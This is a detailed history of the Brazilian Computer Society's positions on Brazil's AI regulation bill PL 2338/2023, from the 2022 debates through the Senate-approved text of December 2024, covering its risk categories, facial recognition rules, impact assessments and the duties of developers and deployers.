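# The Brazilian Computer Society on Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

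## The society and the AI bill of 2023

The Brazilian Computer Society (Sociedade Brasileira de Computação, SBC) is a scientific society for computing, founded in 1978. PL 2338/2023 is a bill (*projeto de lei*, PL) to regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. The Senate passed a revised version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

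The bill takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could cause more harm. Pacheco's text bans a few uses as "excessive risk", allows a longer list of "high risk" uses subject to additional duties, and applies lighter general rules to everything else.

### How the society takes a position

The SBC is a non-profit association based in Porto Alegre. Its *Plano de Gestão 2025-2027* (2025) describes it as the largest scientific society for computing in Latin America. Raimundo Macêdo (2022), its president at the time, wrote that it serves teachers, students, researchers, professionals and enthusiasts. He reported 27 special committees, each for a subfield of computing, and 223 representatives at institutions. Two years later, the SBC (2024) reported 29 committees and more than 40 events.

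The SBC's 2019 statute, the *Estatuto Social Consolidado da Sociedade Brasileira de Computação*, lets organisations join as institutional members, but only founding and full members can vote or stand for office (article 5). Full members are individuals who work in computing or a related field, so companies have no vote. One of the society's aims is to watch government policy that affects computing, in order to secure the country's technological emancipation (article 2).

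The society's president represents it in political forums (article 12), the director of publicity coordinates the release of its positions (article 20), and the director of professional relations follows bills in both houses of Congress (article 22). A council of ten elected members can make decisions, by electronic vote if necessary (articles 26 to 28), and the general assembly of members has authority over both the board and the council. None of these articles sets a special procedure for technical notes, so only the note itself or the minutes can show whether the council voted on it.

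The SBC's *Ata da Reunião de Diretoria e Conselho realizada em 14/11/2023* (2024) records one decision that did go through the full process, on a master's programme for schoolteachers. The board and council debated it, the president put it to a vote, and the council members present approved it unanimously.

In this history, an official note is a document that the society issues in its own name. Members' opinions do not count, even when the member holds office. For example, André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, vice-president of the SBC from 2019, was one of nine specialists who signed a technical note on an earlier AI bill, PL 21/2020. The note came from the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institution. In it, FGV (2022) called for penalties and for a liability model based on the level of risk. Because the SBC did not issue the note, these demands are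 not SBC positions.

### The magazine issue of July 2022

Signed articles in the society's magazine, *Computação Brasil*, should be read with the same care. In July 2022, ten months before Pacheco's bill, the magazine devoted an issue to AI ethics and regulation, *Ética e Regulação na Inteligência Artificial* (2022). Carvalho wrote in his introduction that the contributors had been asked for their own views, and some plainly disagree. Macêdo's editorial comes closest to an institutional statement, since he signed it as president. He reported that the SBC had set up a working group on AI regulation a year earlier, and took no side on any bill.

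Carvalho saw two difficulties for legislators. A law has to cover a very large number of applications that differ in risk and autonomy, and it has to reduce risk and assign responsibility without stifling research and new products.

On the first difficulty the contributors split. Cristina Godoy Bernardo de Oliveira, João Paulo Cândia Veiga and Fabio Cozman, who work in law, political science and engineering, thought a single legal framework for AI almost impossible. They compared three models:

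- Formal regulation means a statute with sanctions behind it. Courts can enforce it and are less likely to contradict one another, but it is costly, slow to change and hard to fit to so many uses.
- In regulated self-regulation, the companies of a sector agree on rules and police themselves. The three authors expected this to work for banks, which fear scandal, and to fail in young and unstable markets.
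- Co-regulation divides the work between the state and the private sector. They recommended it for robotics and for neural networks, whose workings are hard to make transparent.

Their conclusion was that Brazil should choose a model sector by sector.

Patricia Gomes Rêgo de Almeida, who coordinated innovation and digital strategy at the Chamber of Deputies, was more hopeful about a national law, provided it contained little detail while the technology was still changing. Non-binding instruments such as standards, certification and codes of conduct would supply the detail. She wanted a regulatory agency to run audits with help from universities, under a national committee that would bring together academia, standards bodies and the three branches of government.

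Fernanda Bragança and Renata Braga, who study AI from a legal perspective, worried that rigid rules could discourage development, and that vague ones could protect nobody and leave companies unsure of the law. They described an international trend towards setting legal duties according to whether the risk is low, medium or high. In their view, PL 21/2020 had taken up this idea only in very general terms.

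Other contributors wrote about what any such law would have to measure. Flávio Corrêa da Silva and Nina Hirata argued that ethical demands on a system must become technical requirements against which somebody can test it. Marlo Souza, who chaired the SBC's special committee on language processing, wanted people to know when an algorithm is deciding about them and which of their data it uses. He also warned that an impact assessment is only as good as its match with the real harm, and pointed to proposals to involve the people on the receiving end. Claudia Bauzer Medeiros, SBC president from 2003 to 2006, traced bias in data and algorithms back to the people who collect, design and interpret. She proposed three roles for the society, the first of which was to advise legislators. (SBC representatives did later address the Senate on the bill.)

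These short magazine pieces argue mostly from principle and foreign examples. They are useful for the history of the bill because they set out, in the SBC's own publication, most of the choices the bill's drafters were about to make.

### From PL 21/2020 to Pacheco's bill

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck wrote PL 21/2020, and the Chamber approved a revised text in September 2021. In *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, Senator Eduardo Gomes (2024) summarised that text as ten articles, mostly principles and guidelines, that left the detailed rules to each sector's regulators. In February 2022 the Senate joined the bill to two of its own, and Pacheco appointed a commission of 18 jurists to draft a text that could replace all three. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Ferreira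 Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who drafts the report.

The jurists held twelve public hearings with 54 speakers in April and May 2022 and an international seminar in June. They also invited written contributions, which Senate staff sorted by topic in the Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022). Opinion on PL 21/2020 divided largely by sector. Most business associations that wrote in praised a law of general principles. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, feared that the principles would come with no means of putting them into effect, and several academic groups agreed. The list of contributors has 103 entries and does not cover speakers at the hearings. The SBC is not on it, but Veiga, one of the magazine's authors, appears as an individual.

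The commission's membership also drew criticism. Bragança and Braga pointed out that it included no technical specialists, although some had spoken at its hearings. Civil society organisations objected that it had no Black or Indigenous jurists and ignored regional balance, as Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) recounts. In December 2022, the jurists delivered a report of more than 900 pages that included a draft law. Pacheco introduced this draft as PL 2338/2023 with, according to Gomes, few substantive changes.

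### How the original text works

The definition of an AI system determines which systems the bill regulates. Article 4 of Pacheco (2023), *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, covers computer systems with some degree of autonomy that infer how to reach given objectives and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence a real or virtual environment. These systems may use machine learning, or logic and knowledge representation. Academic contributors had complained that PL 21/2020 left out systems that follow logical rules and do not learn, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Pacheco's definition includes such systems because it covers logic as well as machine learning.

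The same article divides responsibility between suppliers, who develop a system for the market or for their own services, and operators, who use one. Private, non-professional use does not make someone an operator.

Before a system goes on the market or into service, its supplier must make a preliminary assessment of its level of risk and keep a record (article 13). For a general-purpose system, the assessment must include the uses the supplier indicates. The supervising authority can reclassify a system and can punish a fraudulent or incomplete assessment. However, companies assess their own systems, and they must notify the authority when they find a high risk (article 22) but not when they find a low one. The authority would therefore have to search for private systems whose risk was rated too low. In a later version of the bill, the assessment was only good practice and no longer a duty,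 according to a document from the Câmara dos Deputados.

**Excessive risk.** Article 14 bans three kinds of system:

- those that use subliminal techniques to induce people to behave in ways that endanger their health or safety
- those that exploit the vulnerabilities of specific groups, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same end
- those with which public authorities score people on their social behaviour or personality, and use the score illegitimately or disproportionately to control access to goods, services and public policies.

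The first two bans also cover behaviour that contradicts the law's own foundations, a much vaguer test than danger to health. Article 15, on remote biometric identification, is in the same section but is a restriction with exceptions.

Article 17 lists fourteen high-risk uses, including school admissions and the monitoring of students, recruitment and dismissal, credit scoring, access to essential services, medical applications, the administration of justice, criminal investigation and border control. Nearly all are defined by purpose rather than technique, so the same statistical model could be high risk when a bank uses it to score borrowers but not when a shop uses it to forecast demand. Under article 18, the authority can add new uses that meet at least one of nine criteria, such as scale or harm that is hard to reverse. It must first hold a public consultation and a hearing, and analyse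 the regulatory impact.

All suppliers and operators must have basic governance measures, including transparency and information security (article 19). For high-risk systems, article 20 adds technical documentation, automatic logs, tests of accuracy and robustness, measures against discriminatory bias, and means of explaining results. Human supervisors must be able to override a high-risk system or shut it down. Public bodies have further duties under article 21 and must stop using a system if they cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks that its impact assessment identifies.

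The **algorithmic impact assessment** is the heaviest duty (articles 22 to 26). A person or team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge, and with functional independence, must work through four stages: preparation, understanding the risk, mitigation and monitoring. They record the foreseeable risks, the benefits, the likelihood and severity of harm, the number of people it could affect, the test results and the remaining risk. Where harm could be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The assessment continues for as long as the system is in use, with public participation in the updates, and its conclusions are made public except for trade secrets. The bill partly addresses Souza's worry about assessments that miss the real harm by letting the authority require affected groups to take part in the assessment itself, though it does not oblige the authority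 to do so.

**Authority and sanctions.** Pacheco's text leaves the federal executive to designate a regulator (article 32), which would act as the central body for the law and coordinate with existing sector regulators (articles 33 and 34). This is fairly close to Almeida's agency and far from the purely sectoral approach of Oliveira, Veiga and Cozman. Under article 36, the authority could issue warnings, suspend a system, forbid the processing of certain databases, and impose fines of up to R$50 million per infraction. For a private company, the fine would also be capped at 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil. Anyone who develops, supplies or uses an excessive-risk system would face at least a fine, and a company would also have to suspend some or all of its activities.

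For research and innovation, the authority could approve regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under supervision (articles 38 to 41). Article 42 lets research institutions, among others, mine copyrighted works for data under certain conditions. The bill has no general exemption for research, but it requires the preliminary assessment only before a system reaches the market or goes into service.

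### Facial recognition under the bill

Facial recognition is an example of a technology that can be regulated by use. A phone uses it to compare a face with the one its owner has stored, while a camera network over a public square can use it to compare every passing face with a police list, and most of those people will never know.

The owner of the phone has no duties under the bill, because the use is private. The manufacturer is still a supplier and must carry out the preliminary assessment. It is less clear what that assessment should conclude, because Article 17 lists "biometric identification systems" as high risk without defining them. A narrow reading would exclude phone unlocking, which only confirms a claimed identity, while a broad reading would require every phone maker to carry out an impact assessment.

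Article 15 sets much stricter rules for public security than the ordinary high-risk duties. Police could use continuous remote identification in public places only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual criminal case. They would also have to be prosecuting a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years, looking for a victim or missing person, or responding to a crime in progress. A public official would have to check each match before anyone acted on it. Article 21 also requires prior rules against discrimination and forbids the processing of data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly allows it. Article 15 covers only public security, so a shopping centre that scanned its visitors would have only the ordinary high-risk duties.

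All these cases carry the risk that biometric data will be stolen. In the 2022 magazine issue, Anne Magály de Paula Canuto, who researches biometric authentication, pointed out that a customer's face cannot be replaced like a stolen password. She recommended stronger security and a full analysis of each context of use, but did not call for a ban. Pacheco's text requires information security for every system, whatever its risk, so it does cover facial data stored on a phone.

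Some civil society groups had asked the jurists to ban facial recognition outright, and criticised them for declining. The dispute continued in the Senate. *PL 2338/2023*, a briefing on the 2024 version by Brazil's internet steering committee (CGI.br), still listed the exception for public security and criminal justice among the bill's disputed points.

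## What the society told the Senate, 2023–2024

The SBC's known record on PL 2338/2023 in these two years consists of a speech that André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho gave for the society at a Senate hearing in October 2023 and a national AI plan, published in June 2024, that touches on regulation. No SBC technical note or motion on the bill is known, but there may be one among the written contributions in the Senate committee's files.

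In a numbered motion of 7 April 2016, the society expressed "enormous concern" about draft bills that would have amended the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law (SBC, 2016). Other organisations issued similar documents on PL 2338/2023. Coalizão Direitos na Rede published *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) in August 2023, three months after the bill was introduced. In May 2024, ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, sent Senator Gomes's office its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024). The note covered the substitute text, a full replacement for the bill's wording, that Gomes had presented two weeks earlier.

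### The hearing of 19 October 2023

The Senate created its temporary internal committee on AI (CTIA) in August 2023 to examine the jurists' draft and the other AI bills, with Gomes as rapporteur. The committee devoted its seventh meeting to how to define AI, which rights it affects and what kinds of system exist. The transcript, Senado Federal's *7ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), lists eight invited speakers, who had up to ten minutes each. Carvalho, who directed an institute of mathematics and computing at the University of São Paulo (USP), joined by video in place of Thais Batista, the SBC's president. Because he spoke as her representative, his speech counts as a statement by the society, unlike the FGV note he had signed earlier.

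He spoke about the opportunities that regulation should avoid shutting off, and spent most of his time on statistics. He cited a forecast that the world AI market would reach US$2.5 trillion in 2032. Latin America and the Middle East had the smallest shares of the market in 2022, together 14.26%. Brazil did not appear in his tables of the countries that invest most in AI, though Argentina appeared in the one for private investment.

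The other figures were mostly about people. Brazil was losing young graduates and professors to employers abroad, and it trained slightly fewer AI specialists than the Netherlands, which has less than a tenth of Brazil's population. Carvalho cited a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in China, which counted about 200,000 AI specialists worldwide in 2017. USP ranked fifth among universities for top specialists, but with only about 60, and he cautioned against reading too much into one good result. A separate index ranked Brazil 35th in the world for AI overall and 21st for talent.

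He concluded that Brazil needs regulation that prevents abuses, but that it must also create opportunities to develop AI. He said the country has too few specialists, start-ups and research centres, and that the centres have little money. Unless that changes, he said, Brazil will have excellent AI regulation but no international standing in the field.

This is a good argument for spending money, but it gives little reason to change the bill. Carvalho did not mention a single article of PL 2338/2023 or ask for an amendment. None of his figures measures the effect of regulation, and Brazil had fallen behind on them before it had any AI law. The index undercuts his emphasis on people. Brazil ranks 21st for talent but 35th overall, so it must be doing worse on something else, such as infrastructure or government strategy, which the index also covers.

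No senator questioned him. Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-president, had already left for another meeting. Gomes called the presentation impressive on the need for investment and training, then turned to publicity for the hearings. He also said Brazil would need "a living law" that could regulate without impeding, but he credited that conclusion to his conversations with the jurists, members of Congress, platforms and others.

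Two other speakers disputed that regulation threatens innovation, without naming Carvalho. Nina da Hora, who works in computing and runs the Instituto da Hora, spoke before him. She called it disinformation to claim that the bill could paralyse science and technology, and objected to descriptions of Brazil as lacking the people or research for AI. She said universities such as USP and Unicamp had tried to develop the technology for Brazilian conditions decades earlier, until political and private interests diverted the work.

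André Lucas Fernandes, founder of the Recife law and technology institute IP.rec, spoke straight after Carvalho and made the stronger objection, arguing that rules give innovators more stability and predictability than a legal vacuum does. He said good developers already document how they build and correct their systems because doing so helps them find errors and lowers costs. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, to which IP.rec belongs, had also argued in its August note that regulation would help AI serve innovation and scientific progress. These arguments address the general fear of regulation, but they don't show how much the bill's duties would cost a small start-up, and nobody at the hearing offered a figure.

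Others shared Carvalho's concern about public support for AI. Diogo Cortiz, of the Catholic University of São Paulo, complained that the national AI strategy had no budget or well-defined goals. Even Fernandes thought the bill did too little for innovation, offering little beyond regulatory sandboxes, but he saw promoting the technology as mainly the executive's job.

### The AI plan of June 2024

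Eight months later the society published a much fuller statement, *Plano de Inteligência Artificial da Sociedade Brasileira de Computação* (Paes, Silva and colleagues, 2024). Nine specialists wrote it, in a committee that Carvalho led with Teresa Ludermir, of the Federal University of Pernambuco. The plan is an official position, since it presents its proposals as the SBC's own and Batista signed the foreword. In their message in the society's annual report, the president and vice-president gave the plan a prominent place but did not mention the bill (SBC, 2024).

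Gomes presented reports on the bill on 7 and 18 June 2024, and the committee held further hearings from 1 to 3 July, according to Senado Federal. In their chapter on ethics, Paes and colleagues mentioned an AI bill the Senate was voting on, but did not give its number or comment on its wording.

Their diagnosis repeats Carvalho's and adds detail. Brazil has an active research community with too little money. The country invests far less in AI than the other G20 countries, and its applied research centres receive much less than similar centres abroad, even those in countries with smaller populations and economies. Most research groups cannot afford the latest graphics processors needed for generative AI. Brazilian researchers rarely attend the largest international conferences. The plan's explanations include high fees and air fares, an evaluation system that leads graduate programmes to favour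 journals, and the many part-time students, whose grants are small compared with salaries in computing.

Few Brazilian companies sell AI products that can compete abroad, and start-ups lack finance, mentors and trained staff. Paes and colleagues also said that start-ups face complex regulatory barriers, but gave no example. Brazil had no general AI law at the time, so these barriers must come from other legislation.

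The main proposals are about capacity:

- **Education.** Brazil would train teachers first, then bring basic AI literacy to at least half the population in the medium term and to everyone in the long term. It would also expand AI courses at every level and use affirmative action to widen access to them.
- **Computing power.** Researchers would apply to use a shared national infrastructure, run by a consortium of government and universities. It could be a single site, several regional ones, or a network that links machines the universities already own.
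- **Research.** The government would expand the research centres, pay for conference travel and offer grants to new PhDs who settle in Brazil.
- **Companies.** Start-ups would get incubators, credit guarantees and investment funds with public and private money, and foreign specialists could get special visas.

The plan looks ahead to 2030 and calls for a timetable within three months of its adoption. Its indicators for education, research and business, such as PhDs awarded and patents licensed, have no target numbers. The literacy goal is more definite, but the plan gives no date for "medium term".

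Other scientists shared the concern about the workforce. *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), from the Academia Brasileira de Ciências, the national academy of sciences, had opened with an analysis of the workforce Brazil needed for AI. The academy is separate from the SBC.

The society proposed that Brazil first approve a minimal law that lets companies innovate with legal certainty, then develop a "robust" framework in the medium term. It said legislators should consult specialists, avoid duplicating existing rules and leave room for periodic revision. It also wanted existing regulations simplified.

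In an annex on research, however, Paes and colleagues complained that Brazil was late in aligning itself with regulation abroad, including the European Union's AI Act and international technical standards. They argued that standards and regulatory procedures make AI more reliable and can help Brazilian companies meet expectations abroad. The EU's act is long and detailed, so supporters of a European-style law and supporters of a much lighter one could both quote the plan.

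### Risk classification

The society is not on record saying how the law should sort AI systems by risk. It said in the plan that ethical and social risks should guide legislation and that transparency matters most in critical applications. Both statements fit the bill's system of risk levels, but they would fit a short law of principles equally well. The plan's proposals on regulation do not cover which uses to ban, which to list as high risk or who should decide.

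Other speakers at the Senate hearing did address this. Fernando Malerbi, of the Brazilian Diabetes Society, argued for risk levels by saying that an app that misjudges the nutrients in a meal is less dangerous than one that misses retinal disease. Gustavo Zaniboni, representing govDADOS, a personal data governance association, criticised fixed lists. He said that risk depends on the application, so a law that labels all biometrics high risk treats a phone lock like mass surveillance.

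Zaniboni also described three programs that screen job applicants. One searches CVs for keywords, another uses AI to interpret the CV but a simple score to decide, and the third uses a trained model to decide. All three could unfairly reject the same person, but he feared that the law would cover only programs that use AI. An employer could then avoid its legal duties by choosing a cruder method that was worse for applicants.

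His complaint about fixed lists applies more to biometrics than to the rest of Pacheco's high-risk list, which mostly names purposes. The hiring example is harder to answer, because any AI law has to distinguish AI from ordinary software. Computer scientists are well placed to judge whether a legal definition does this sensibly, so an SBC opinion would have been useful here. The committee returned to risk on 1 July 2024, when the Senate held a hearing on preliminary assessment and the criteria for excessive and high risk.

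### Duties for high-risk systems

The society had more to say here, although it did not write in terms of legal duties. Paes and colleagues wanted AI systems to perform equally well for different populations and proposed public test data that reflected Brazil's diversity. They also asked for audits of algorithms and for evaluations that cover fairness, accountability and transparency as well as accuracy.

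Pacheco's text has similar requirements for high-risk systems, but the SBC was writing about AI in general. It did not specify which of its measures should be compulsory, or for whom. It has no recorded position on the algorithmic impact assessment.

Equal performance is a useful standard for some kinds of bias, such as a facial recognition system making more mistakes with Black people. It is less useful for a problem Zaniboni had described at the hearing. Nursing courses have historically admitted more women than men, so a model trained on past admissions will probably continue to favour women, even if every record is correct. Such a model could reproduce the old decisions equally accurately for both sexes, pass the test and still discriminate. More diverse data would not fix this, because the bias is in the decisions themselves. Evaluating fairness, as the society urged, might reveal the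 problem, but only under a suitable definition of fairness, which the plan does not provide. Zaniboni suggested that an ethics committee should first consider whether to automate such a process at all, which could also be part of an impact assessment.

He also doubted that developers could meet the bill's demand for explanations. His example was a small neural network that read handwritten digits correctly 97.7% of the time. When it failed to recognise a six, he could not explain why, even as a developer. He therefore wanted the law to focus on the development process, as aviation rules do, with transparency and audits. His objection is serious for neural networks, but he overstated it by extending it to all AI. The bill also covers systems that follow logical rules, and those can show which rule they applied. The SBC asked for transparency and audits too, but took no position on whether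 the bill's duty to explain results was workable.

### Supervision

The society has no recorded position on who should enforce the law. Pacheco's text left that choice to the federal executive, and the national data protection authority (ANPD) openly asked for a central role. Its representative at the Senate hearing, Lucas Borges de Carvalho, argued that Brazil's data protection law already applies to many of the bill's high-risk uses because they involve personal data, and that regulating AI separately could lead to conflicting rules. He admitted that the ANPD would need strengthening before it took on the work. Malerbi expected sector-specific regulation in health and had already discussed it with staff at Anvisa, the health regulator.

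The SBC's request to avoid duplicate regulation resembles the ANPD's warning. It does not imply support for the ANPD, since Congress could avoid duplication either by putting one authority in charge of everything or by leaving medical AI entirely to Anvisa.

Paes and colleagues also called for audits in the plan without specifying who would carry them out. Since companies would classify their own systems, an outside auditor could find mistakes that an internal one had reason to overlook. In the plan, the society neither adopted nor rejected Patricia Almeida's 2022 proposal to give audits to a regulatory agency.

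### Research and innovation

In both the speech and the plan, the society accepted that Brazil needs to regulate AI but warned against rules that would hold back Brazilian development. Most specifically, it asked for a minimal law first and a fuller one later.

Starting with a minimal law is sensible because AI changes quickly, as Paes and colleagues pointed out, and a detailed law can soon be out of date. But they did not say what the minimal law should contain, and legislating in two steps is hard to reconcile with the legal certainty they also wanted. A start-up that designed its product for the first law would know that a fuller one was coming, but not what it would require.

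Delay also harms the people subjected to these systems. Fernandes had told the Senate in October that inequality exposed a large and mostly Black part of the population to surveillance, facial recognition and false matches. A minimal law could address these uses first and leave the rest for later. That would meet much of his concern, but the SBC did not propose this.

In Carvalho's speech and the plan's proposals on regulation, the society also did not request a research exemption or comment on the bill's sandboxes or its rules on mining copyrighted works for data. This is surprising for a society of researchers. Fernandes wanted the bill to distinguish people who develop AI outside the market from commercial suppliers, and ITS Rio addressed sandboxes, start-ups and research in its note to Gomes.

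## The text the Senate approved in December 2024

A broad exemption for research and testing entered the bill in November 2024, although there is no record of the SBC asking for one. By then Gomes had been redrafting the bill for seven months. DataGuidance (2024), a legal news service, counted seven versions of his report, the last three within about a week.

### From April to the vote of 10 December

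Gomes released a preliminary substitute text on 24 April 2024 and took comments until 9 May. According to Mondaq's *Senate Commission Presents Substitute for Artificial Intelligence Act*, the text merged ten bills, kept the categories of excessive and high risk, and required companies to classify their own systems through a preliminary assessment. The assessment remained compulsory in the June reports and the 4 July revision. On 9 July the committee postponed its vote.

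The Senate's timeline for Pacheco's bill lists the speakers at the hearings in between. Marcelo Almeida of ABES, the Brazilian association of software companies, spoke about risk categories on 1 July, alongside the national confederation of industry (CNI) and an AI trade association. Paula Guedes spoke for Coalizão Direitos na Rede the next day. The timeline lists nobody as representing the SBC at the July hearings or the September hearing on self-regulation.

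Gomes made the main change on 28 November, when his *Complementação de Voto* (a supplement to the rapporteur's report) made the preliminary assessment voluntary and widened the exemptions. He said the revised text would regulate systems more after they are in use and much less beforehand, in contrast to Europe's precautionary approach. The change is consistent with the SBC's request for a minimal law, but not with its complaint that Brazil was slow to align with Europe. An opinion article in Brasil de Fato accused the government of helping to dismantle a proposal that could have made Brazil a global reference.

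The last dispute was about online platforms. In his second supplement, the *Complementação de Voto* of 3 December, Gomes took the AI systems of internet applications, such as social media feeds, off the high-risk list because he found the entry too generic. He still wanted regulators to be able to add high-risk uses that threatened the integrity of information or the democratic process, and cited the United Nations, Unesco and the G20 in support.

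Two days later Gomes dropped that criterion too. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the transcript of the committee's meeting on 5 December, also records the deletion of article 31, on the risks of generative AI to rights, the environment and information. An amendment by Senator Marcos Rogério added a new article 77, which leaves the use of AI to moderate and recommend online content to separate legislation (Senado Federal, *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*). Gomes cited freedom of expression both when he kept the criterion and when he removed it, so politics explains the change better than the reasons he gave. Brasil de Fato reported that a deal between government and opposition allowed the committee to approve the text that day by symbolic vote, without recording how each senator voted.

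The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December. It rejected every floor amendment that senators had not withdrawn. Four senators, Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta, registered their opposition. The Senate formally sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

Gomes explained his changes by citing senators' amendments and did not credit the SBC with any change. In committee he thanked supporters of the text, including the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, the CNI and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. He did not name the SBC or ABES, but he did not present the list as complete.

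### What counts as AI

The Senate published the approved text, with final revisions, on 19 December (Senado Federal, 2024). Article 4 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, with some degree of autonomy, infers from the data or information it receives how to generate results. The results now include "content", so the definition also covers systems that write text or make images.

Unlike Pacheco's definition, the new one names no techniques, so it should age better. But it is less clear about software that follows hand-written rules, because coverage depends on whether a program "infers" anything. Zaniboni's example, a program that searches CVs for keywords, probably does not.

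Senator Rogério Carvalho wanted to go much further and limit the law to models too complex for anyone to analyse. Gomes refused because this would narrow the law too much. He was right, because even a simple scoring formula that is easy to analyse can lead to unfair rejections. The SBC has no recorded position on the definition.

### The risk lists

Article 13, on excessive risk, keeps Pacheco's three bans in revised wording. It adds bans on systems that enable the production or spread of child sexual abuse material, on autonomous weapons, and on systems that assess people's personality or past behaviour to predict whether they will break the law. The weapons ban has a large gap because article 1 exempts systems that serve only national defence.

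The ban on predicting offences is also hard to reconcile with article 14, which classifies the profiling of individuals by administrative authorities to predict infractions as high risk rather than banning it. A tax agency's fraud-prediction system could fall under both articles.

Real-time facial recognition in public places moved into the list of bans, with four exceptions:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable evidence against the suspect and no other available means of proof
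- searches for victims and missing people, or serious and imminent threats to life
- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other court-ordered restrictions.

This is stricter than Pacheco's text for private companies. A shopping centre could no longer scan its visitors in real time unless one of these exceptions applied. The change is less clearly stricter for the police, because Article 13 no longer requires a specific federal law for such use, and the exception for arrest warrants could justify scanning a crowd whenever somebody in the city is wanted.

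Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses, two fewer than in 2023, and several are narrower. Credit scoring no longer has its own entry, though the entry on access to essential private services might still cover some of it. In education, systems that select students or judge their progress count as high-risk only when they are a determining factor, while student monitoring stays on the list unless its sole purpose is security. The biometric entry covers systems that recognise emotions and excludes those that only confirm a person's identity. Phone locks are therefore excluded, which Pacheco's wording had left in doubt. A closing paragraph excludes AI that performs a narrow procedural task or does not influence the outcome.

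Article 15 lets the SIA, the national system of AI regulators that the bill creates, add uses to the high-risk list if they meet at least one of ten criteria. These cover, for example, how reversible the harm is and whether the system significantly affects a vulnerable group. Article 16 requires public participation and an analysis of regulatory impact before a use is added. Regulators must also hear the affected industries and provide a transition period. Sector regulators then draw up the precise lists for their own markets, and a company that disagrees with a high-risk label can petition them.

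Article 18 of Pacheco's bill would have let the authority extend the list of bans as well as the high-risk list (English translation in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*, 2023). Article 15 of the approved text mentions only high risk. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) says that bans can be added but not removed, but neither article 13 nor article 15 provides a way to add one.

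One of the old criteria was large-scale deployment. Gomes deleted it because most AI systems learn from large volumes of data, so the criterion could apply to nearly all of them. This confuses the size of the training data with the scale of deployment. Pacheco's criterion concerned the number of people affected, the area covered and the duration of use. A model trained on millions of images may serve only one clinic. The SBC has no recorded comment on this technical mistake.

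On classification as a whole, the society had asked only that ethical and social risks guide legislation, and the lists meet that request.

### A voluntary first check

Under article 12, a company "may" carry out a preliminary assessment before it releases or uses a system. The assessment counts as good practice, which can help the company if it later faces sanctions and can give it priority in conformity assessment. Article 29 makes the preliminary assessment compulsory for developers of general-purpose and generative AI. It is optional for all other systems unless a sector regulator requires it. The ANPD, working with the sector regulators, can still reclassify a system and order an impact assessment.

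Gomes received the case for lighter rules largely through senators' amendments, and his summaries name the senators but not ABES or any other association. Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting the provisions on preliminary assessment. Gomes rejected this, saying the assessment was important for sorting systems by risk, but in the same document he made it voluntary. Five days later he defended making it voluntary as a concession to economic freedom.

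The complaint about burden has some merit, because most AI products are nowhere near the high-risk list and a compulsory assessment for each would create a lot of paperwork for products such as spam filters. Skipping the assessment also does not exempt a company from the rules, because article 14 applies to the use whether or not anyone has assessed it. But Pacheco's text required a record even when the supplier found a low risk, and an inspector could ask to see it. Under the Senate's text, a company that misjudges its system or chooses not to assess it may have no record to show, and the regulator has to find the system some other way.

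Coalizão Direitos na Rede wanted article 12 rewritten because it was concerned about economic concentration. It feared that large groups could leave high-risk development to other firms, absorb those firms later and so avoid the legal duties. Companies could plausibly get around any rule that is gentler on small developers this way, and article 12 does let sector regulators simplify or waive the assessment. But a regulator could end the waiver when a larger company buys the firm or its system, so the risk does not justify burdening every small developer. Requiring a short assessment record from anyone working in one of the twelve listed fields would keep most of what Pacheco's rule offered with much less work.

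The SBC has no recorded view on whether the check should be compulsory, but making it voluntary moves the bill towards the lighter law the SBC had requested.

### Developers and deployers

The Senate text replaced the suppliers and operators in Pacheco's bill with developers, distributors and deployers (*aplicadores*). Article 18 gives developers and deployers separate lists of duties for high-risk systems. A developer must record the governance measures it took while building the system, log its operation, test its safety, and supply the information that deployers need to interpret its results. A deployer must document the relevant stages of the system's life, its tests and the degree of human oversight, and check its accuracy and any discriminatory results. Both must act against bias that arises from the system's application. All these duties require reasonable efforts, given the state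 of the art, and sector regulators can relax them.

Dividing the work between developers and deployers is sensible, since a hospital cannot document how someone else trained a model. A deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose legally becomes its developer. Three amendments would have removed the reference to purpose, but Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can change the risk by itself.

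People affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review (article 6). These rights now depend on the state of the art, which partly answers Zaniboni's objection that developers cannot always explain a neural network. Article 8 waives human supervision if there are effective alternatives and supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, which is a lenient test for high-risk systems.

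The algorithmic impact assessment remains compulsory for high-risk systems, but articles 25 to 28 are much less detailed than Pacheco's version. The method must cover at least the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures against harm and how well those measures work. The text no longer requires an independent team or the four set stages, and regulators decide when the public takes part. The assessment must still come before release and continue through the system's life, and its conclusions are public apart from trade secrets. A company that learns of a serious unexpected risk must immediately tell the sector regulator and the other companies in the chain.

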